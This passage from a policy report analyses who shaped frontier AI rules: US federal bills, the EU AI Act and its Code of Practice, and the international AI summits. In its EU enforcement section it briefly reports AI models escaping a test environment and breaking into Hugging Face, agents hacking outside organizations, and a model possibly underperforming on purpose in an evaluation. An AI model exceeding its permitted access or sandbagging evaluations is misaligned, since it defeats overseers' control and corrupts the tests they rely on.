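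But the new preemption clause was better for some groups than for others. It spared state laws on child safety, privacy and consumer protection, which matter most to Public Knowledge, but still targeted SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Illinois law, which the AI safety groups had spent three years fighting for. The clause also seems to have become permanent, whereas the June draft would have overridden state laws for only three years. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* criticizes the clause for having no expiration date.

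ARI also objected that state rules would lapse immediately, while the private auditors meant to replace them would take years to set up. It objected, too, that developers would decide for themselves whether a dangerous model's benefits outweighed its risks before releasing it. So the groups did influence the text of the FRONTIER Act, but they didn't get everything they wanted, and the bill may never become law.

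### Anthropic's draft and the coalition's letter

In the fall of 2026, a frontier developer and a coalition of outside groups separately told Congress what a federal law should contain. Twenty organizations and five individuals wrote to Senate leaders on September 16. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) published the letter, whose signatories included AI safety groups such as Encode and the Future of Life Institute, but also Consumer Reports, Common Cause and the conservative Institute for Family Studies.

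A month later, Politico reported that Anthropic had been quietly showing legislators a confidential draft bill. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarizes the report. Mowshowitz had judged the draft stronger than the FRONTIER Act in some ways and weaker in others, so the table includes that bill too.

| Question | Anthropic's draft | FRONTIER Act | Coalition letter |
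|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets safety standards? | Developers write their own safety frameworks | Developers write frameworks that meet minimum requirements set by the Commerce Department | The government, "not AI companies" |
| Who audits? | Independent evaluators registered with Commerce; developers may pay them if the pay doesn't depend on the results | Independent auditors every year, plus licensed verifiers hired by the very largest developers | Independent auditors, on a mandatory basis; the letter doesn't say who pays |
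| When can the government block a model? | When a judge agrees that it poses an imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | When the commerce secretary finds an imminent risk of at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage | The letter sets no threshold |
| Does state law survive? | Not on risk disclosure, outside evaluation or incident reports | Not on catastrophic-risk transparency, audits or incident reports | Yes, and states may go further than the federal rules |

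Anthropic and the coalition disagree most over standards. Anthropic's approach resembles the state laws, under which a company can be punished for breaking its own promises but mostly decides what to promise. The coalition argued that companies "cannot be trusted" to set the rules. The House sponsors chose a middle position, and its effect would depend heavily on how strict Commerce made the minimum requirements.

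Anthropic's draft and the FRONTIER Act set almost the same threshold for how serious a risk must be before the government can act, although Politico emphasized that threshold in describing the draft. They differ more in who makes the decision. Under the House bill, the commerce secretary could stop a model immediately and defend the order afterwards, while under Anthropic's draft, officials would first have to convince a federal judge. Requiring a judge's approval would protect a company from an official with a grudge, but it could also delay action in an emergency.

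Anthropic's public position sounds tougher. Its *Policy on the AI Exponential* says that the government should be able to block dangerous models, with powers beyond current law and the proposals then in Congress. A requirement to go to court first doesn't go beyond the FRONTIER Act, though Anthropic may have been comparing its position with earlier bills. An Anthropic spokesperson said that the draft reflected the Advanced AI Framework the company had been promoting since June. That framework is stricter than the House bill in at least one respect, because it would cover models trained with more than 10^25 operations (Anthropic, 2026), a tenth of the House threshold.

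Anthropic and the coalition seem least able to compromise on preemption. Anthropic told Congress in June not to block state rules unless it passed a "rigorous" federal law, as The American Bazaar (2026) reported, so it would accept the loss of state laws in exchange for a good enough federal one. The coalition wanted a federal minimum that states could exceed. But Public Knowledge, which signed the coalition's letter, has also endorsed the FRONTIER Act, which would stop states from exceeding the federal rules on frontier risks. At least one signatory would therefore accept less than the letter's "minimum threshold" for a federal law.

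Politico didn't report which legislators Anthropic had approached or whether anyone planned to introduce its draft. The company clearly had access, but it is too early to say that it influenced the text of a bill. The coalition's letter had little chance of influencing a bill before the midterms. On the day the groups sent it, Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Congress' AI safety window is closing* that the chance to act before the elections had almost gone.

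### Who held up the Senate bill?

Both sides seem to have slowed the Senate's own bill. John Thune, the majority leader, was negotiating it with Cruz and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. They were close to an agreement at one point in 2026, but disagreements with Anthropic put it on hold, according to Punchbowl's sources, cited in Newsquawk's *US Senators Thune (R), Cruz (R) and Klobuchar (D) were close to*. Anthropic wanted to require developers to disclose risks publicly, and it objected to giving the Commerce Department a continuing power to seek injunctions.

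If the sources are right, this is the clearest federal example of a single frontier developer's ability to hold up a bill. One of Anthropic's two requests would have made the bill stricter, so the company was not simply resisting regulation. But senior senators were apparently willing to wait because of one company's objections, and there is no comparable report of them doing so for a nonprofit.

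According to people close to the talks cited by LaCasse (2026), the senators' main motive for the bill was Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic and his public warning of human extinction. On September 10, Gold (2026, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*) reported that the senators might introduce the bill as early as the following week. By the next day, disagreements had reappeared over how far it should go (Gold, 2026, *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*).

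The negotiators were considering a "duty of care," which would require developers to take reasonable steps to prevent harm. The commerce secretary could ask developers for proof of compliance, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). Stan (2026) explained in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that the draft would also have let the government block unsafe models and overridden state AI laws. So when the coalition demanded two days later that the government set standards and that state laws remain in force, it was objecting to a proposal under negotiation.

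By September 29 the talks had stalled. Cruz told Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, that the two parties still hadn't agreed on the bill. Politico later wrote that the bill had met resistance from Cantwell and some safety-minded groups, who wanted a bigger government role in reviewing models. In October, Cantwell published her own principles, which included a role for federal testing, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026).

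Cantwell probably needed little persuading from the outside groups, since she had led the fight against the state-law ban a year earlier. The groups may have made it easier for other Democrats to hold out. If so, they used their influence to help block an AI safety bill, and whether that was wise depends on whether a stronger one follows.

### Where the bills stand after the midterms

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and take control in January. Bills that haven't passed by then lapse, so their sponsors would have to reintroduce them. The FRONTIER Act went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee on July 23, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists it as pending there. Cruz had said that any committee vote on the Senate bill would have to happen between the election and January. By early December Congress had passed neither bill.

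The new majority should help the outside groups. Cantwell is in line to chair the Senate Commerce Committee, and Democrats have already rejected some proposals that would weaken the California, New York and Illinois laws. But any bill needs Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both houses to override his veto, and he has urged Congress to replace state rules with federal ones. The coalition may therefore have to choose between a federal law that undoes some of its state victories and no federal law until at least 2029.

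The fight over preemption has also continued outside Congress. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that EPIC, a privacy organization, has contested every federal attempt at preemption since December 2025.

### When the White House dealt only with developers

Outside groups seem to have had the least access to the White House in 2026. In June Trump signed an executive order that asks developers to give the government up to 30 days of early access to models with advanced hacking abilities. He had called off an earlier signing because he thought the order too burdensome, and the version he signed cut the period from 90 days. The reported dispute was mainly between officials who worried about security and opponents of regulation such as David Sacks, an adviser to the president, and outside groups seem to have had little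 direct part in it.

Under its own terms, the order is voluntary and creates no licensing system, but a developer that wants federal business would find it hard to refuse. The Trump administration thus moved some way toward the government review that RAND's researchers had sought in 2023, and Mythos seems to have contributed more to that shift than any think tank's paper. That supports one part of the seat-at-the-table claim, because Anthropic could show officials a danger that outsiders could only predict, although it had to build the dangerous model to do so.

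The White House accord of September 29 is the clearest case in which only developers and their suppliers took part. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Two weeks before the accord, the coalition had asked for independent audits, but it wanted the law to require them and had warned that voluntary commitments reach only as far as companies allow.

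The nonprofits' absence probably affected the agreement's details more than the decision to make it voluntary. Trump had already disclaimed mandatory licensing in June, and the agreement could not bind companies that didn't sign it. Outside groups might have argued for rules on who could choose or dismiss the auditors. Some of these details may still be open, because minimum standards for the companies' internal controls aren't due until January 31, 2027.

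Talking to officials without outside groups present didn't always help developers either. In June 2026 the administration used export controls to shut down two of Anthropic's most advanced models. Bot Mutiny quotes Politico's description of "a whirlwind series of phone calls" between officials and the company's executives. No nonprofit seems to have been on those calls, and Anthropic lost access to its own best models until July.

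## Who shaped the EU rules for general-purpose AI?

Unlike the United States, the EU has a binding law on frontier AI. Its AI Act requires developers of general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks, to document how they built them. Developers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce serious risks. The European Commission's first draft, published in April 2021, contained none of these duties. It regulated AI by intended use, banning a few uses and setting strict requirements for others that it classed as "high-risk", such as hiring and policing. OpenAI's GPT-3 had no single intended use, so it didn't fit the scheme.

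The European Commission proposes EU laws. The elected European Parliament and the Council, where national governments meet, each rewrite the proposal, and the three institutions then negotiate a final text in private. Lobbyists can approach the Commission, Parliament or any of the 27 governments, which makes it hard to tell whose requests affected the law.

In 2021, the Future of Life Institute (FLI), which later organized the 2023 pause letter, urged the EU to cover general-purpose systems in its AI rules. A Council draft that November mentioned these systems but mostly exempted them. By June 2022, under France's presidency, the Council was considering strict duties for any that might have high-risk uses. FLI had asked for such rules more than a year before ChatGPT appeared, so it may have helped put the issue on the agenda, but the timing alone doesn't show that it persuaded anyone.

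### What each side asked for

The outside groups wanted developers, rather than the businesses that use their models, to be responsible for the models' risks. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the tech industry, argued in a brief with more than 50 signatories that those businesses lack the access and resources to fix problems that begin in training. The institute also wanted to stop developers from using a legal disclaimer to avoid responsibility.

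FLI agreed with AI Now about disclaimers and made more specific requests. *FLI Position Paper* (Brakel and Uuk, 2023) called for outside assessments of general-purpose systems, checks by developers on how their customers use them, and a new EU agency. Much of FLI's plan depended on assessments, whereas AI Now warned that narrow tests could turn into a "superficial checkbox exercise."

The companies mainly wanted the EU to regulate uses of AI rather than the models themselves. Google told the Commission in June 2022 that it could accept duties to document its models and inform its customers, but it objected to putting most of the burden on developers. That September, OpenAI sent officials a seven-page paper, which Perrigo obtained through freedom of information requests and described in *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (2023). OpenAI argued that GPT-3 was not a high-risk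 system in itself. It asked lawmakers to drop an amendment that would have classified AI as high-risk if its text or images could pass for human work, and it wanted exceptions for uses such as drafting job descriptions.

OpenAI did well by this measure. Parliament's text of June 2023 left out the amendment and included an exemption close to the one OpenAI wanted. "They got what they asked for," Sarah Chander of European Digital Rights told Perrigo. But Google and Microsoft had made the same central argument, so OpenAI's paper may have had little effect of its own.

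The table compares some of the main requests with Parliament's text and the final Act, which negotiators agreed on in December 2023. FLI published its paper in July 2023, too late to have influenced Parliament's version.

| Request | Who wanted it | In Parliament's text, June 2023? | In the final Act? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duties for developers, whatever the model's use | FLI, AI Now | Yes | Yes |
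| No automatic high-risk label for general-purpose AI | OpenAI, Google, Microsoft | Yes | Yes |
| Assessment by outsiders | FLI | Partly: developers had to involve independent experts | No |
| Checks on customers | FLI | No | No |
| A dedicated EU AI office | FLI | Yes | Partly: it belongs to the Commission and is not a separate agency |
| No duty to disclose copyrighted training material | Google, Microsoft, Meta | No | No: developers must publish a summary of their training content |
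| Exemption for open-source models | Google, European AI companies | No | Partly: not for the most powerful models |

The outside groups got the principle accepted that developers have duties of their own, but the Future of Life Institute (FLI) did not get independent checks on whether developers were meeting them. The companies avoided the high-risk label but did not get what they wanted on copyright.

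### Did lobbying weaken Parliament's text?

In March 2023 Parliament's two lead negotiators proposed a high-risk label for systems such as ChatGPT that write complex text without human oversight. By June, Parliament had instead created a separate category for "foundation models," which developers train on broad data and can adapt to many tasks. These developers would have to test for and reduce foreseeable risks, but they would not have to meet all the requirements for high-risk systems.

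*Byte by byte*, a report by Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, treats this change as a success for the companies. Members of Parliament registered 67 meetings on AI that March, the most in any month of 2023 up to October. But conservative members such as Axel Voss thought the high-risk label would cover many harmless activities, so Parliament might have dropped it even without the lobbying.

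Wang Zijian, an undergraduate at Peking University, came to nearly the opposite conclusion about the same text. Wang's *通用人工智能监管决策研究* (王, 2025) uses process tracing to follow the general-purpose rules through four versions, comparing each with the companies' position papers and meeting records. Wang sees the June 2023 text as evidence that Parliament resisted the American companies. The text removed an exemption for developers who ruled out high-risk uses in their instructions and gave open-source foundation models no exemption. Sam Altman had said in May that OpenAI might leave Europe if it couldn't comply. Thierry Breton, the commissioner responsible, replied that the rules were not negotiable, and Altman withdrew the threat within days.

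The two accounts use different baselines. The companies did well compared with the March proposal but badly compared with the 2021 draft, which had placed no requirements on them.

Parliament passed a stronger text than industry's access to lawmakers would have suggested, giving companies duties they had lobbied against. Of the 277 meetings on AI that members of Parliament registered from January to October 2023, 185 were with companies and trade associations, and only about one in ten were with civil society. Most took place before the June vote. The imbalance was worse at the Commission, where senior officials held 84 of their 97 meetings on AI with industry, 12 with civil society and one with academics or research institutes.

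### How two European start-ups entered the final talks

By the summer of 2023, most of the American companies had stopped opposing all rules for general-purpose models and were arguing about which models the rules should cover. Microsoft suggested identifying the most advanced models by the amount of computation used to train them. Google still opposed a separate tier for such models.

The strongest resistance then came from two much smaller companies, Mistral AI in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany. Mistral was only a few months old. Its adviser and shareholder Cédric O had favored stricter regulation as France's digital minister, but in October he said the Act could kill the company. Aleph Alpha met with members of the German government at least 12 times between June and November.

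On November 9, France, Germany and Italy told the other governments that they opposed any binding rules for foundation models. They wanted developers to regulate themselves through codes of conduct. Parliament's negotiators walked out of a meeting over this, according to Corporate Europe Observatory, and for several weeks it was unclear whether the Act would pass.

The compromise of December 9 set two levels of duties. All developers of general-purpose models must provide documentation and publish a summary of their training content, with some exceptions for open-source models. Stricter duties apply to models with "systemic risk," which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations. Wang writes that only GPT-4 exceeded this threshold at the time.

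To explain the softening, Wang considers whether the start-ups had better access, better arguments or more credibility than the American companies. Both groups made much the same arguments, warning that strict rules would make Europe less competitive, and the start-ups had no better technical information to offer. But the start-ups had direct access to their own governments, which trusted them as representatives of European technology.

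The order of events supports this account, because the start-ups lobbied first, their governments then adopted their position, and the negotiators weakened the text. Wang's case for exclusive access is weaker, because it rests partly on finding few records of American companies lobbying national governments, which is poor evidence that they didn't. Documents that Corporate Europe Observatory obtained from the Swedish government show that Google and Microsoft sent position papers to national governments during the talks. Meta sent them a 134-page table with its preferred wording for dozens of provisions. The French government also wanted a domestic AI industry for its own reasons and might have taken the same position without being lobbied.

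"Softening" fairly describes what happened to the rules for most models, but less so for the largest ones. France, Germany and Italy had wanted no binding rules, but they had to accept duties to evaluate the largest models, reduce systemic risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. These duties apply above a threshold of training computation that is a tenth of the one in Biden's executive order. The threshold covers more models each year as developers use more computation. It covered one model in 2023 and now covers every leading developer's best models.

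This episode counts against the claim that building frontier models gives an organization more influence over policy. If better models brought more influence, Google should have had much more than Mistral, which had 18 employees. Mistral's advantage was that it was French and could offer France the prospect of a national champion in AI. No research institute can offer that, so being French would not help a nonprofit much.

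Tallberg, Lundgren and Geith (2023), in *AI Regulation in the European Union*, provide some indirect support for Wang's emphasis on national industries. They analyzed 505 submissions by companies, nonprofits, research institutes and others to a Commission consultation in 2020. Every type of organization supported some mandatory rules, but businesses wanted looser ones, and the gap between businesses and everyone else was wider in countries with stronger AI industries. This may help explain why the fight over the Act became fiercest once European governments had their own AI companies to protect. However, the submissions came before the first draft, so they only show what organizations wanted from AI regulation in general, and Tallberg and colleagues did not measure which organizations got what they wanted.

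### The outsiders who wrote the Code of Practice

The Act describes the duties of developers of general-purpose AI in a few pages and leaves the details to a Code of Practice, a voluntary document that developers can follow to show they comply with the law. Thirteen independent experts wrote the Code, with input from more than 1,000 stakeholders, according to EPR's *Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Other Tech Corporations Sign Code of Practice*. Bengio led the group on technical ways to reduce risks, and Markus Anderljung of GovAI helped lead another.

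The Commission chose experts who were independent of the model providers. An employee of OpenAI or Google could not have been chosen, so not building frontier AI was close to a requirement for one of the most influential roles in AI regulation. This is some of the best evidence against the claim that an organization must build frontier AI to influence policy. The experts still had to work within an Act that politicians had already negotiated, and the Commission decided whether to approve their text.

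The experts published three drafts between November 2024 and March 2025, and the final version in July 2025. Two provisions changed in ways relevant to the question of who shaped the rules.

The first draft listed six systemic risks:

- cyberattacks
- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- loss of control over AI
- the use of AI to automate AI research
- large-scale manipulation
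- large-scale discrimination

The March 2025 draft moved discrimination to a list of risks that developers could choose to consider, and it no longer included automated AI research as a separate item. The final Code lists four risks that developers must always assess: cyberattacks, weapons, loss of control and harmful manipulation. Developers must also consider a wider range of risks, including threats to fundamental rights, but they decide which of these are systemic.

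A shorter list meant less work for developers. Outside groups disagreed about what the Code should contain, and the change disappointed civil rights groups but matched the priorities of many AI safety groups, which worry most about weapons and loss of control. The change alone therefore doesn't show whether the experts were giving way to companies or following their own judgment.

The provision on outside evaluation became more specific over time. The first draft included independent testing as a general commitment and left many details open. The final Code requires qualified outsiders to evaluate a model for systemic risks before its release. A developer can skip this if the model is at least as safe as a comparable one that has already gone through the process, or if the developer searched early for qualified evaluators and found none.

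These exceptions could turn out to be large. Even so, the experts restored a version of the outside assessment that FLI had requested in 2023, which the companies had defeated and the negotiators had left out of the Act. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, complained in March 2025 that the draft still contained burdensome external risk assessments. The experts kept them, which is good evidence of influence on the text.

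### Privileged access, or rules that were still too strict?

Model providers attended separate workshops with the experts, while most other participants were limited to written comments and large online meetings. In April 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, a German watchdog, called this privileged access and argued that it had weakened the Code. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, gave their argument some support when she welcomed the final text as "co-designed by AI stakeholders" and "aligned with their needs," according to IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general purpose AI code of practice*.

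The workshops had a practical purpose, because experts writing rules for testing unreleased models need to know how companies test them now, and only the companies can explain that. However, the experts could have published what the companies told them, which would have let other participants check any claim that a test was unworkable.

Industry complained too. Meta said the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act, and refused to sign. According to *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025), the US administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign. Both sides had an incentive to complain whatever the Code contained, so their complaints don't prove that it was balanced. The comparison of drafts is more informative, and suggests that developers got a narrower list of risks but failed to get rid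 of outside evaluation.

Because the Code is voluntary, every developer could also threaten not to sign. A strict code that no major developer accepted would have embarrassed the Commission, so the experts had to consider what companies would tolerate. But this threat was limited, because a developer that refuses to sign still has to obey the Act and prove its compliance another way, while signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines.

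Most of the leading developers signed the code. Kroet (2025) reported 26 initial signatories, among them Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. The European Commission's list also includes Anthropic, Mistral and Aleph Alpha. The home governments of Mistral and Aleph Alpha had wanted a voluntary code instead of binding rules, but the EU adopted both. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. DeepSeek and Alibaba, two of the leading Chinese developers, are not on the list.

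### What the EU can enforce now

The duties for general-purpose AI took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2, 2026. It can now evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). On August 24 the AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information, with extra questions for those whose models pose systemic risk. Mätzler describes the requests as less simple than their title suggested (*Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*).

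In July 2025 dozens of European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause in the Act's rules for high-risk systems and general-purpose models. Gao (高, 2026) reports in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* that the Digital Omnibus, an amendment the EU passed in 2026, postponed the high-risk rules to December 2027 and August 2028 and added a ban on AI that makes sexual images of people without their consent. The amendment did not postpone the general-purpose duties, which were missing from the 2021 draft. They became enforceable on their original date, before the high-risk rules that were at the center of that draft.

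### Outsiders wrote the rules, but developers have the information

The AI Office can demand information, but it needs to know what to ask for. In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had left their test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Brando Benifei, one of the two members who led Parliament's work on the Act, complained that the EU had learned about it from a company's blog post. The unit responsible for evaluating models had 36 staff at the time, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

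The Code depends on developers' knowledge. The experts wrote detailed rules about procedure but left some of the most important judgments to the companies, which must define levels of risk and decide which are acceptable. A stricter code might have set the limits itself. The experts may have thought the science was too young for fixed limits, but they also lacked the companies' internal test results, without which any number they chose would have been easy to attack.

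FLI has tried to reduce this dependence by working on the enforcement rules, which get much less public attention than the Act did. In March 2026 the Commission published a draft that would let its evaluators examine a model's weights and use any access the developer's own staff have. The Commission could also make developers switch off logging that would reveal what the evaluators were testing. In *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*, Uuk (2026) supported these powers on FLI's behalf and asked for more, including access to versions of a model without its safety measures. One of his examples was METR's evaluation of OpenAI's o3, in which METR could not rule out that the model had deliberately underperformed.

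Uuk also wanted stronger rules on conflicts of interest, but not immediately. He proposed that until August 2028 people be allowed to move straight from working for a developer to evaluating models for the Commission, because so few others are qualified. Although FLI is among the industry's harsher critics, he was conceding that much of the expertise is at the developers.

The Act is facing its first serious test. In October 2026 the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that had hacked outside organizations, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). It was unclear whether the Act applies to a model that escapes while its developer is still testing it. If it doesn't, the AI Office will have the least power over unreleased models, which outsiders also know the least about.

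## What have outside experts contributed to the AI summits and the international science report?

Since 2023, governments have held a series of international summits on AI. Their agreements there are not binding, so the main thing anyone can gain is influence over the agenda. Outside experts had a good deal of that influence at the first two summits, in Britain and South Korea, and much less at the next two, in France and India.

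### Who was at Bletchley Park?

The British government under Rishi Sunak called the first summit for November 2023 at Bletchley Park and limited it to frontier AI. Matt Clifford, one of the main planners, said the small venue left room for about 100 people, according to UKTN's *AI Safety Summit will be limited to ‘about 100 attendees’* (2023). The UK government's *Introduction to the AI Safety Summit* (2023) promised places to countries, academics, civil society groups and companies "who have already done thinking in this area." That condition favored organizations that already studied catastrophic risk.

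The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), the official list of participants, names 120 organizations: 46 from academia and civil society, 40 from industry, 27 foreign governments and seven multilateral bodies. Academic and civil society groups outnumbered companies, few of which trained frontier models. The categories are rough, though, since officials listed Apollo Research, an evaluator, under industry and Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute, which trains its own large models, under academia.

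AI safety groups were well represented at the summit. The Center for AI Safety, the Future of Life Institute, GovAI, RAND and the Alignment Research Center, where METR began, all attended. More than 100 organizations and individuals, including Amnesty International and Britain's Trades Union Congress, signed a letter of protest to Sunak. They called the summit "a closed door event" preoccupied with remote existential risks (Cantwell-Corn, 2023, *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”*). They wanted ministers to discuss people whom an algorithm had fired or unfairly profiled for a loan.

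Two of the protesters, Mozilla and the AI Now Institute, were invited. No trade unions were invited, nor were the large human rights groups that signed. An organization's area of work seems to have affected its chances of an invitation more than whether it built models. Those left out could attend the AI Fringe, a separate series of events around the country, but ministers did not negotiate there.

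The UK government told Parliament that 28 governments had signed the Bletchley Declaration. The signatories, including the United States and China, acknowledged the risks of frontier AI and agreed to work on them together. This was close to what AI safety groups had been asking for since the pause letter in March. It doesn't clearly show their influence, though, because Sunak was hearing much the same warning from the labs as from their critics. In May, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had signed a statement, written by the Center for AI Safety, that ranked extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

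### Who staffed the UK's AI Safety Institute?

At the summit, Sunak also launched the AI Safety Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. It grew out of a taskforce led by Ian Hogarth, a technology investor who had published an essay that spring urging the labs to slow down. The taskforce's advisers included Bengio and Paul Christiano, who had left OpenAI and founded the Alignment Research Center. Yarin Gal, an Oxford professor, was an early research director. The institute's staff also included Geoffrey Irving, who had worked on safety at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and Jade Leung, who had worked at GovAI and then OpenAI.

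Some of these people had learned about frontier models inside a lab, which partly supports the claim that one has to build such models to understand them. But they could then use that knowledge in a government that builds none. The institute still needed the companies' agreement to test any unreleased model.

### The Seoul commitments

Britain and South Korea co-hosted the next summit in May 2024. Ten countries and the EU signed its main declaration, and 27 countries and the EU signed a longer ministerial statement, according to the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). The most important result was the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, a promise by 16 companies that four more joined later.

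The full text is in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each company agreed to:

- assess the severe risks of its frontier models before releasing them and, where appropriate, during training
- set thresholds above which a risk would be intolerable
- explain how it would keep risks below those thresholds
- publish all this in a safety framework before the summit in France

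Companies promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep a risk below the threshold. The text gave outsiders a small role. Companies would consider independent evaluations "as appropriate" and explain how, "if at all," they involved civil society and academics.

Only companies could sign, so this is the clearest case of a role that outside groups couldn't have. The ideas also came largely from companies. *From Turing to Tomorrow*, a history of British AI regulation, traces them to frameworks that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already adopted. But METR had helped invent that kind of framework, so some of the content originated outside the labs and reached Seoul through them.

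### Did the companies keep their promises?

The governments at Seoul set up no body to check, and outside groups took on the job. The Midas Project (2025), a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, found just after the deadline that most of the original 16, including Meta, xAI and Mistral, had not done everything they had promised. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the UN's telecommunications agency, refers to this tracker in its own account of the commitments. METR keeps a similar list, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, which looked like this in December 2025:

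| What the company had published | Signatories |
|---|---|
| A framework for severe risks | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI |
| Something narrower | IBM, Samsung |
| No framework | 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI |

Twelve of the 20 signatories had published a framework, which is a better record than it sounds because the 12 include all the leading American developers. But none of the three Chinese signatories had published one, and *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) treats IBM and Samsung as having failed as well.

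Publishing a framework was also easier than keeping to it. In July 2026, seven outside reviewers working for the Future of Life Institute concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause if their systems approached a danger threshold, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). The institute campaigns against these companies' plans, and several of the reviewers share its fears, so their conclusions deserve some skepticism. But the frameworks are public, so anyone can check the conclusions by comparing versions.

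The companies have a defense, since the Seoul text allowed their approaches to "evolve" as long as they explained the changes publicly. A company could therefore raise its own threshold as a model approached it and still claim to be keeping its word. Bengio anticipated the general problem when he welcomed the commitments but told Tech Monitor (2024) that they would obviously need regulation alongside them. California, New York, Illinois and the EU have since written frameworks into law, which did more to advance the idea than the pledge did.

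### Who writes the International AI Safety Report?

The governments at Bletchley also commissioned a scientific review of what advanced AI can do and how dangerous it is, with Bengio as chair. Shortly before the summit, the Carnegie Endowment (2023) had published a similar proposal for an impartial international panel that would inform governments but have no regulatory power. The similarity doesn't prove that British officials copied the proposal.

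The rules for the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) give the chair a lot of power. He decides the scope, appoints the writers and senior advisers, and has the last word on the text. Governments nominate an expert panel that comments on drafts. The chair can overrule any objections that remain at the end, but panel members may have theirs recorded in a footnote or appendix. The report is not allowed to recommend policies, which probably makes it easier for governments with opposing views to take part.

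The 2026 edition of the report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) had a panel with nominees from more than 30 countries and international organizations. Its writers came mostly from universities, but also from GovAI, Apollo Research, Epoch AI and other outside groups. None of the listed writers or senior advisers worked for a frontier developer. Eighteen companies, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, reviewed a draft, as did about 30 civil society organizations, including the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research group. The companies and civil society organizations had the same formal standing as reviewers, and the writers adopted whichever comments they thought appropriate.

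The report's writers still needed evidence from the companies. Their finding that attackers were using AI in real cyberattacks drew on security analyses by AI companies. They also reported that several developers had added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. No outsider could have learned this without the developers' cooperation. The British government also has influence over the process, because its institute provides most of the secretariat.

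### Do policymakers use the report?

It's hard to name a policy that the international science report changed. It makes no recommendations, so there are no proposals to look for in later laws, and a citation alone doesn't prove influence. The California working group's report, which became the basis for SB 53, does cite the international report. Rishi Bommasani and Scott Singer, the California report's two lead writers, then helped write the 2026 international edition.

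The same overlap exists in Europe. Bengio chaired the international report while working on the EU's Code of Practice, and Markus Anderljung, who also helped write the Code, informally reviewed the report's 2026 edition. These people would probably have brought similar ideas to Sacramento and Brussels without the report. It may have helped them mainly by showing that their views were close to those of experts nominated by 30 governments.

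Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice minister of foreign affairs, told Bengio in Paris that the first full edition of the international science report was "very, very long" and that she had read only 100 of its 400 pages in Chinese, according to Hersey's *Paris, where the world left AI safety and regulation concerns behind* (2025).

### How Paris dropped the subject

France hosted the third summit in February 2025 and renamed it the AI Action Summit. It had more participants than Bletchley, and they were much more varied. Knott's *Paris AI Summit summary* reports that they now included the European and international trade union confederations, which had both signed the 2023 protest letter. According to RUSI's *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*, President Emmanuel Macron announced €109 billion of private investment in French AI, and banners in the main hall read "AI Science, not Science Fiction."

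The organizers of the Paris summit marginalized work on frontier risks. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher who attended, writes in RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* that companies presented their safety frameworks in hotels around the city and that the international report was discussed in a back room. Hersey compared the summit's statement with an early draft, in which governments promised "clear monitoring" of progress on the Seoul commitments. In the final version they merely "note" those commitments, and a passage on the network of government safety institutes is missing. The statement's text, as published by the Prime Minister of Canada, also doesn't mention the international report.

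Fifty-eight countries signed the statement, but the United States and Britain refused. Britain complained that it was vague about global governance and national security, while US Vice President JD Vance told the summit he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety.

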